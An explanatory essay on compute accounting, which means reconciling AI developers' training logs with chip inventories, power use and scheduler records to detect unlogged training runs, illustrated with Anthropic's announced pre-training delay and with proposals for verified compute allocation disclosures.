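# Checking AI developers' training logs against their total compute and energy use

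## Why a training log cannot show its own omissions

Compute accounting means checking what an AI developer reports about its use of computers against independent measures of what those computers could have done. The developer keeps a training log, which lists the dates, chips and amount of computation for each training run. Every entry in the log can be accurate even if a whole run is missing. An unlogged run is any training, whether a whole run or part of one, that used the developer's compute but does not appear in its log. To look for one, a checker needs a total from another source, such as the number of chips the developer had, the invoices it paid or the electricity its data centres used. The checker then compares the sum of the logged work with that total and tries to explain the difference.

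The subject has become more important in practice because AI companies have begun to make promises about training itself, including promises to hold off on some of it temporarily.

### Anthropic's delayed run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it was delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presented the company's recent measures as first steps towards a law he wants for the whole industry. In the passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security around its weights (the numbers that make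 up a trained model). He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But the company has not stopped all training, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points to a note in the essay where Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

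A commenter under the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. It is unclear how anyone outside the company would know. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter commentary hostile to the company, argued that nobody outside saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts.

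The announcement has a little independent support. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and its prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new base model. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems a fair inference, but it doesn't establish what the chips were doing during the delay.

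Press accounts of the prospectus blurred the difference between pausing a training run and delaying one, which matters to anyone checking a log. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and Hindustan Times (2026) both reported that Anthropic had "paused" training, and also that the filing referred to delaying pre-training. If a company pauses a run that has begun, its log shows a run with a gap in it. If it delays a run that has not begun, its log has no entry for that run, just as it would if the run had gone ahead and nobody had recorded it.

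An outsider who wanted to test the claim that no large pre-training run took place in those weeks would need to know about all of Anthropic's chips, wherever they are. That includes chips in the highly restricted clusters that the company has set up for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The outsider would also need a record of what each group of chips was doing and some reason to believe it. Even then, they could not confirm the announcement's claim that Anthropic had once meant to start in November without seeing its planning documents. Chip records would also not fully answer the LessWrong commenter, because chips busy with later stages of training look the same whether the company held back a run or had none ready.

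Some outsiders do get access to AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent from 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, but it was studying how fast the company's models were improving, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Amodei wants evaluators with "employee-like access" in every frontier company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the companies are so far giving less access than that, partly to protect their intellectual property. Under those conditions, a check based on total compute and energy use has some appeal because it may require companies to reveal fewer secrets.

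### What the chips are doing

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage in building a large language model. The model processes a very large amount of text and other data, predicts what comes next, and adjusts its weights after each batch to predict better. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Developers often group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as post-training. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce output, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to try out ideas before they commit a large cluster to them.

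Training and inference overlap in the hardware. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate attempts before they can be scored, so a good part of the computation is inference. A chip that is producing text may therefore be serving a customer or helping to train the next model.

A large developer keeps its chips in clusters, groups of machines with fast links between them, and many teams want the same machines at once. A program called a scheduler allocates the machines (Slurm is a common one in research computing). A researcher submits a job and specifies the number of chips, the length of time and the project account. The scheduler puts the job in a queue. When enough chips are free, it picks the next job by priority, reserves specific machines for it and starts the program. When the job ends or crashes, the scheduler frees the machines and records who submitted the job, which machines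 it held, and when it began and ended.

A scheduler's records are a natural source for a training log. They show, for example, that a job held 500 chips and what its owner named it, but they usually don't show what the program computed. They also cover only the machines that the scheduler controls.

### Chip-hours, operations and two kinds of percentage

A chip-hour is one hour of one AI accelerator, the specialised processor on which developers train and run models. Anyone who gives a figure in chip-hours has to specify whether it counts the hours chips were available or the hours they were in use. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and total FLOP is the usual measure of how much computation a training run took.

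A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips has a capacity of 720,000 chip-hours over 30 days (720 hours). If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, close to the peak of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, then one chip-hour at peak speed is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the cluster's capacity is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Over the month, the scheduler assigned 648,000 of the 720,000 available chip-hours to jobs, an allocation rate of 90 per cent.

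One of those jobs was a training run that held 500 chips for 20 days, or 240,000 chip-hours. At peak speed the chips could have performed 8.64 × 10²³ operations in that time. They did less useful work than that, because chips wait for data, for memory and for one another. A standard approximation puts the arithmetic of training at six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) and each token (each fragment of text in the training data). For a model with 30 billion parameters and 1.92 trillion tokens:

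6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.92 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.46 × 10²³ FLOP

Dividing this by the 8.64 × 10²³ operations that the chips could have done gives a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 40 per cent. MFU is the number of operations that a model's training requires in theory, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak in the same time.

The allocation rate can be high even when the chips do very little computation. If a job holds its chips for a week while the program hangs, the allocation rate still counts the whole week. Chip-hours and operations therefore measure different things, and a checker has to make an assumption about MFU to convert one into the other.

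### What a tamper-evident log proves

The obvious way to make a log more trustworthy is to stop anyone from rewriting it. A tamper-evident log does something close to this with a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint, such that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. The developer computes the fingerprint of each new entry from the entry itself together with the fingerprint before it:

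hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint and H the hash function. Every day, say, the developer deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider. If someone afterwards changes entry 12, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint that follows, and the chain no longer matches the deposited copy. Deleting an old entry or slipping in a new one between two others has the same effect.

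This guarantee is useful, but it covers only what happens after the deposit, and an entry may have been false when the developer wrote it. A run that nobody entered has no fingerprint, so leaving it out breaks no link in the chain. If a developer carried out 41 runs and entered 40, the chain of 40 will pass every test. Numbering the entries does not help, because the developer numbers only the runs it enters.

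A developer can reduce omissions by having the scheduler write the log entries automatically, which makes forgetfulness an unlikely cause of any that remain. The checker still has to ask about machines that the scheduler does not manage and whether the entries describe the jobs properly.

A training log is correct if its entries are true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A checker can test correctness by reading an entry, inspecting the resulting model, or running a sample of the logged work again on trusted hardware to confirm its result and how much compute it used (re-execution). None of these tests can establish completeness, because each starts from an existing entry. Similarly, financial auditors can trace a recorded payment to its invoice, but they need the bank statement to find payments the company never recorded.

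### The balance

The nearest thing to a bank statement for a training log is the capacity of the chips. In any period, each available chip-hour went to something or to nothing, which gives:

**capacity = logged training + experiments + inference + evidenced idle time + residual**

The residual is the part of the total not explained by any logged entry or by idle time backed by evidence. The month might look like this for the invented cluster.

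| Item | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capacity | 720,000 | 100% |
| Logged training | 240,000 | 33.3% |
| Experiments | 150,000 | 20.8% |
| Inference | 200,000 | 27.8% |
| Evidenced idle time | 72,000 | 10.0% |
| Residual | 58,000 | 8.1% |

The idle time here is the tenth of capacity that the scheduler never assigned. The residual is the chip-hours it assigned to jobs that appear in none of the developer's accounts of its work. The explanation may be mundane, such as crashed jobs, hardware tests or a team that keeps poor records, but it may also be a training run. At an MFU of 40 per cent, the residual's 58,000 chip-hours amount to about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, enough for an unlogged run about a quarter the size of the logged one.

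The equation always balances, because the residual is whatever remains. It can be used to check the log only if the capacity figure comes from an independent source. If the developer calculated capacity by adding up its log entries, the residual would be zero every month, even if the log was missing entries.

Idle time also needs evidence, because a developer that labels the leftover hours "idle" without support has not explained them. Scheduler records and power readings might both provide that evidence, though they have different weaknesses.

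The accuracy of the logged entries matters just as much. If the log had overstated the training run as 298,000 chip-hours instead of 240,000, the residual in the table would have disappeared, along with any sign of the missing work, because the entry would have included hours that something else used. A checker therefore cannot establish that a log is complete by reconciling the totals without also testing whether the entries are correct.

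Anthropic's continuing research makes its announced delay harder to check with this balance. The company never claimed that its chips would stand idle, so a checker cannot test the delay by looking for an unused data centre. The checker would expect substantial figures for experiments, inference and post-training, and would have to establish that neither these categories nor the residual was large enough to contain the early weeks of a flagship pre-training run. On 30 November the company promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the 14 days after its training, which raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Tech Trenches objects that the essay provides for no log of which jobs used the new model. Such a log would help, but the jobs that mattered most to a checker would be missing from it.

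### Where the idea came from

Proposals to measure compute as a way of checking developers' claims go back at least to 2020, when Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and many co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a survey of ways developers could make verifiable claims. One of its recommendations was high-precision compute measurement, in which one or more AI laboratories would estimate in great detail the computing power used in a single project and report on whether others could adopt the method. This would help establish a correct figure for that project, but it would not show what the laboratory's other chips were doing.

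In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) addressed the harder question of how a government could be confident that a forbidden training run had not happened. Shavit proposed proving this partly by proving which other runs had happened. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. An inspector reads the snapshots from a random sample of chips and asks the developer for the transcript that matches each one. The two sides then verify that retraining from the transcript would, with high probability, have produced that snapshot.

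The scheme can reveal runs that the developer never logged because the inspector starts from the chip and works back to the log. An unlogged run can show up as a snapshot without a transcript. The inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If one chip in a hundred took part in an unlogged run and still holds a snapshot of it, a sample of 300 chips has only about a 5 per cent chance of missing all of them.

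The scheme also requires governments to track chips through the supply chain, because a developer could otherwise understate how many it has. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in circulation by 2023, many of them without the necessary security features. Because these chips are unmonitored, the system could detect only training runs above a certain size. The scheme does not cover small-scale training, including much fine-tuning.

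*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates checks on declared uses of compute from checks on undeclared uses. For declared uses, a verifier must confirm that models and outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier must confirm that all use of known data centres is accounted for and, separately, that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

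One of the paper's proposed methods is very close to the balance above. Trusted chips re-run parts of the declared work to check whether the declarations are accurate, and the verifier compares the sum of declared compute with an expected total, which it estimates from sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues count these sensors among the open problems, along with the modelling needed to predict a workload's best achievable MFU and its power draw. They expect methods of this type to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They also focus on large-scale compute, meaning thousands of chips over several months. Verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) would apply the same accounting to ordinary corporate reporting. Under this proposal, a developer would regularly report how it divided its compute among uses, and an outside auditor would check the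 report.

The balance can only reveal unlogged work in data centres the checker knows about. Chips in a hidden data centre are not counted in capacity, so their work adds nothing to the residual. The logs could therefore account for every chip-hour at the known clusters while a large training run took place elsewhere.

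## Deciding which chips and which period the account covers

A checker finds the capacity figure in the balance by adding up the hours each chip was available, so the account starts from a list of chips. The list should include every accelerator the developer could have used in the period, whoever owned it. It gives each chip's owner, site and type, and the dates it entered and left service. An invented developer's list for June might look like this.

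| Owner | Site | Chip type | Number | Entered service | Left service | Chip-hours in June |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Developer | A | Nvidia H100 | 1,000 | before June | – | 720,000 |
| Developer | A | Nvidia H100 | 400 | before June | end of 15 June | 144,000 |
| Cloud company | B | Amazon Trainium2 | 2,000 | 11 June | – | 960,000 |
| Partner selling access to the developer's model | C | Nvidia H100 | 300 | before June | – | 216,000 |

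The last column totals 2.04 million chip-hours, and a mistake in almost any other column would change that total or what it means. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs auditors to verify both this inventory and how the developer divided it among uses.

### Owned, rented and partner chips

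A checker cannot draw up the list of chips from the developer's own asset register. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind's parent company owns the chips and allocates some to the lab, but outsiders can barely see how large that share is. Epoch AI estimates from public evidence that DeepMind used around half of Google's AI compute in 2025, with a plausible range of a third to two-thirds. For a lab like DeepMind, the checker would need the parent company's whole list and a record of who had which chips.

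Rival developers also rent chips from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, whose own AI lab had been using it. Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, agreed to rent 110,000 from SpaceX starting in October. Under such leases, two developers might both list the same chip for the same week, or both omit it. Comparing their lists would reveal double entries if both used serial numbers, but a chip missing from both would appear only in the owner's records.

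It is harder to decide whether to count partner compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the developers' models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding the chips involved could change a developer's total by roughly 10 to 25 per cent. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, and booked only a fifth of the revenue. A checker who worked from the developers' bills would therefore count the chips for Anthropic but miss them for OpenAI in that period, although they were doing the same kind of work.

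I would be wary of leaving such chips out if the account is meant to find unlogged training, because their output can come back to the developer. A reasonable argument for leaving them out is that the developer may have no power to switch them to research.

Text that a partner's chips generate for customers can become training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which sets out how VCAD could work, proposes that developers record for each inference job whether its output feeds into training. Dean and Larsen count external compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a company can gradually start using it without anyone deciding to deceive. They want developers to state explicitly in their reports that they are not using it. Lifland adds that a developer could do AI research with another company's publicly available models. The other company's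 chips would not belong on the developer's list, so the developer's use of those models needs a separate entry.

### Testing the list from outside

As with the training log, a checker who starts from the list can confirm only what is on it. To find missing chips, the checker must start with a supplier's deliveries or the machines on the floor and check whether each chip is on the list.

Shipment records are probably the best place to start. If 2 per cent of the chips a supplier delivered are missing from the list, a random sample of 150 serial numbers from the supplier's records has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the supplier may have sold the chips to an intermediary such as a server maker, and its records may not show where they went next. No public register shows this either. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will create records of some chips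 shipped abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States.

Inspectors could also count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments could begin this immediately if they had access to the sites, and could install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. A count covers only the places inspectors visit, and counting boxes is less reliable than identifying the chips inside them. US prosecutors have alleged that a smuggling scheme used replica servers to deceive inspectors (Exame, *Nvidia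 exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*, 2026), but no court has yet ruled on the claim.

Leases can reveal a site that the list omits, and a grid connection limits how many chips a known site can run from the grid. Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt connection. Epoch AI uses a range in which a data centre draws 1.1 to 1.7 times the power of its computing equipment, because of cooling and other overheads. That leaves 59 to 91 megawatts for the equipment, enough for 40,000 to 63,000 H100s at about 1,450 watts per chip, including its share of the server and network. The checker can reject a list that claims 80,000 chips there, but cannot tell whether the site has 45,000 or 55,000. The limit does not hold if the site generates some of its own power.

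Satellite images help most in showing when large sites grew. SpaceX's filings give no capacity figure for the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's satellite-based model indicated that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. But images of a roof cannot show how many racks are running under it, and small sites may not look like data centres. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a buyer of computing power who found AI servers running in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop.

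Outside estimates of even a whole company's compute have wide ranges. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. It based this mainly on a figure for Anthropic's power capacity in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. An estimate like this might reveal that a list omitted half the chips, but not that it omitted a tenth, because the listed total would still be well within the interval.

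### Chips that report where they are

United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the location of compute among the things that verifiers can check now or in the near future. One method is to have a chip answer a message from a server at a known place. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × response time

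If a chip replies to a server within one millisecond, it is no more than 150 kilometres away from that server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify that key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against physical tampering among the problems that still need research.

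The closest commercial tool is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators install on their servers to report on the chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia has not given a start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. Even if all 100,000 chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the tool would cover only about 2 per cent of that total.

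The tool has other gaps for this purpose. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but cryptographically proves a chip's identity only for the last two, which excludes Hopper chips such as the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted in early November that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. A checker might therefore have to get that data from the operator.

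Nvidia is promoting its location verification tool as a way to combat smuggling, for which knowing the country may be enough. To account for training, a checker would also have to know which building a chip is in and who is using it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That might not be enough to distinguish Colossus 1 from Colossus 2, which are both near Memphis. The difference matters because Anthropic rents all of the first but only part of the second. Even an exact location would not show whose job a chip was running.

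### How much an incomplete list can conceal

Unlisted chips appear on neither side of the balance, so a residual of zero is no evidence that the developer has none. If the developer with 1,000 listed chips has another 250 that the checker doesn't know about, those 250 don't change the residual.

The size of the run they could perform depends on their number, the hours available, their peak speed and the MFU:

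unlogged FLOP = missing chips × hours × peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU

For 250 H100s over 720 hours at an MFU of 40 per cent, this gives about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, three-quarters of the compute used by the training run in the developer's log. For a leading company such as Anthropic, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate is roughly 120,000 H100s, which could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. That is more than the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. Only better evidence about the number of chips, not closer study of the listed ones, would reduce that figure.

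A minimum size for inclusion makes sense only if it applies to the developer's chips in total, rather than to each data centre, because several small sites could train one model together. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run that none could support alone. At the same MFU, 5,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and twenty such sites about 10²⁶. This is an upper estimate, since slow links between sites would probably lower the MFU, and Scher and Thiergart do not measure by how much.

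A training run spread across several sites also appears as a separate job in each site's records, and none of these records shows the run's full size. The log must use the same identifier for the run at every site, or the checker may mistake one large run for several small experiments. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypted connections between chips as a possible way to verify which chips were working together, but how to do this securely is still an open research question. If the sites are in different countries, the checker also needs those countries to cooperate. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* makes this point about a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, which would depend on the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

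### Adding up unlike chips

The 2.04 million chip-hours in the table combine H100s with Trainium2s, which do different amounts of work in an hour. The usual solution is to convert everything to H100-equivalents, but the resulting total depends on which property of the chips the checker compares.

Epoch AI compares chips by their peak arithmetic speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion such operations per second and a Trainium2 1,299 trillion, so one Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. Chips could also be compared by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors. Bandwidth often limits text generation, where the processors are idle much of the time until the model's weights arrive. The manufacturers' specifications give about 3.35 terabytes per second for the server version of the H100 and 2.9 for the Trainium2, so by this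 measure one Trainium2 would count as 0.87 of an H100.

| Measure | One Trainium2 in H100s | Site B's hours, converted | Developer's total | Site B's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 0.66 | 630,000 | 1.71 million | 37% |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.87 | 831,000 | 1.91 million | 43% |

If Site B only served customers, the developer could report the same work there as either 37 or 43 per cent of its compute, depending on the conversion ratio it used. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios. Fixing the ratios before the period begins would also help, so that nobody can choose one after seeing the result.

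Neither measure suits every chip. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that memory bandwidth figures usually refer to a separate memory beside the processor, whereas chips from Groq and Cerebras have memory built into the processor. It also argues that an operation may accomplish more on one chip design than on another, so comparing peak speeds can mean comparing different units of work.

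A checker can avoid most of this by balancing each chip type separately, in its own chip-hours. An unexplained 50,000 Trainium2 hours then doesn't depend on how chip types are converted, and the checker needs to convert only to find a company-wide total or the size of a possible run. This requires a breakdown by chip type, which companies may not publish. Anthropic's prospectus describes four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, that the company runs as a single shared resource, but gives no percentages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

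### Where the period begins and ends

Accountants use the term "cut-off" for the rules that decide which period an item belongs to. For chips, the start date is usually the difficult one to set. Suppose the 2,000 Trainium2s at Site B arrived on 1 June but entered service on 11 June. A checker who counted from delivery would add 480,000 chip-hours of capacity that the developer could not have used, and the residual would be too large by that amount.

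Gaps like this are common. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, once reported that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 69 per cent of the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was in operation. Nscale, a neocloud that is building a campus for Anthropic, had 461,000 accelerators active or under contract, of which about 50,000 were active, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*.

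Contracts offer a clearer start date, but an account that relies on it can miss early use. The campus will enter service in four lots, and Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi* explains that the service period for each lot begins when Anthropic accepts it, regardless of when the servers arrive. Machines can run before acceptance, if only for testing. It is safer to list chips from the day they arrive and classify the early hours as idle, as Dean and Larsen do with new racks, provided there is evidence that the chips were idle.

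Training runs can also cross the boundary between periods. A run that held 500 chips for 20 days from 19 June would use 144,000 chip-hours in June and 96,000 in July. If the developer logs runs only when they finish, June's account will be missing 144,000 chip-hours, and July's will include 144,000 more than the chips could have supplied to the run that month. The log should assign hours to the dates on which the chips worked, and the checker should confirm that the two parts add up to the whole run. Shorter periods split more runs. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which means a 20-day run would always span at least two periods. But longer periods make it harder to see when the work took place.

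Training in one period can build on work done in an earlier one. For example, a developer can resume training from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. If the developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model by the end of May and another 10²⁴ in June, an accurate account of June would show only a tenth of the training behind the model. Generated data raises the same problem. If one model generated text in May and another trained on it in June, the chip-hours used to generate the text would count toward May.

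The remedy is an opening inventory. The developer lists the checkpoints and generated datasets it holds on the first day the account covers, with a fingerprint of each, the compute used to make it and when that compute was used. The dates matter because, in the case of Anthropic's delayed run, someone reading an account for January alone could not tell whether pre-training began that month with fresh weights or resumed from a checkpoint made in December.

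## Accounting for every chip-hour

With the chips and the dates fixed, the checker can turn to what the chips did. Take an invented developer that had 100,000 H100s in service throughout a 90-day quarter:

100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million chip-hours

Its training log has one entry for the quarter, the final training run of a new flagship model, which occupied 15,000 chips for 60 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Even if that entry is accurate, it accounts for only a tenth of the capacity.

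### How much compute final runs take

A final training run produces the model a company releases. Companies also use compute to run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that about $500 million of the R&D total went to the final runs for OpenAI's released models. A log of those runs would have covered about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending.

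These numbers are rough. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess that the company was spreading its research costs over two years. The estimates for the final runs are even less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which gives a range of 86 million to almost 400 million chip-hours.

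Denain and Wu then compared the R&D compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later. Both companies disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share taken by final runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
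| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, though that is a lower bound. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending. Spending is a better guide to chip-hours than operations are, as long as a chip-hour of research costs about as much as a chip-hour of final training.

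These proportions may have changed since then. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's prospectus that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and serving paying customers for at most 27 per cent. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides spending between these categories, or how much of the larger share went on final training runs.

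Even an unusually open developer may leave out its research and test runs. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the official training of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, excluding earlier research and test runs. That is about 57 days of work for those chips. Even if DeepSeek had owned no others, it would have had to explain another 1.6 million chip-hours to account for a 90-day period.

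### Logging everything else

VCAD is meant to fill the gap by having the developer log all its work. Lifland proposed it on 10 November 2026, and wants the auditor to check the claimed division and look for hidden uses. Lifland considers publication desirable but less essential than the audit. A week later, Dean and Larsen set out what the company would have to record. Every entry has the chip type, time window and chip-hours, and the other fields depend on the work.

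| Type of work | User | What the entry records | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents that this job started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training | None |
| Internal inference | Key | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training | R&D jobs that the model launched |
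| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Work that the monitor was watching |

The company keeps no transcript where it has agreed not to retain the data. The links between entries are a sensible addition, because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. They also help a little with finding omissions. If an agent's entry points to a job that is not in the database, the checker knows that an entry is missing, but the links can't reveal a missing job that no other entry points to.

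The company then adds up the chip-hours and decides which work advanced the capabilities of its models. Dean and Larsen include any work with some positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They suggest that AI classifiers and people sort the work together, and admit that the boundary is hard to draw. A false label would move hours from one category to another without changing the total.

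Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with figures for a made-up company. Serving customers takes 19 per cent of its compute, safeguard classifiers (models that watch for misuse) 4 per cent, capabilities R&D 64 per cent, other R&D 4 per cent and idle chips 7 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent is customer inference whose output the company trains on. A caption describes this 2 per cent as part of the 19, but the chart adds up to 100 only if it is separate. They appear to count it towards capabilities R&D, since they give that category 66 per cent elsewhere.

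Each fortnightly disclosure would give these shares, together with the company's methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities R&D, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used a tenth of all compute outside capabilities R&D would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, but one that used a hundredth would have only a 26 per cent chance.

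Dean and Larsen want developers to make the disclosure through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers and move later to financial filings or a dedicated law. They estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

Some of this goes back to *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, which also published Lifland's proposal. It suggests that the US government could require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose results they publish. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the allocation. They would need a reliable total to do so, because a company that left some of its work out of the database would report every share as a percentage of a total that was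 too small.

### What the scheduler, the chips and the network record

The developer fills in the database, so the checker also needs records that are generated automatically. The scheduler's records are the most complete of these.

In the example, the scheduler assigned 183.6 million of the 216 million chip-hours to jobs, an allocation rate of 85 per cent. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports similar, older figures from Meta. Two research clusters with 24,000 chips between them averaged 83 and 85 per cent utilisation, apparently measured as the share of chips assigned to jobs.

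The developer's database now includes experiments and inference as well as the final run, and it accounts for 164.16 million chip-hours. The scheduler assigned 19.44 million more than that, and the checker can ask for the records of the missing jobs by job number, owner and date.

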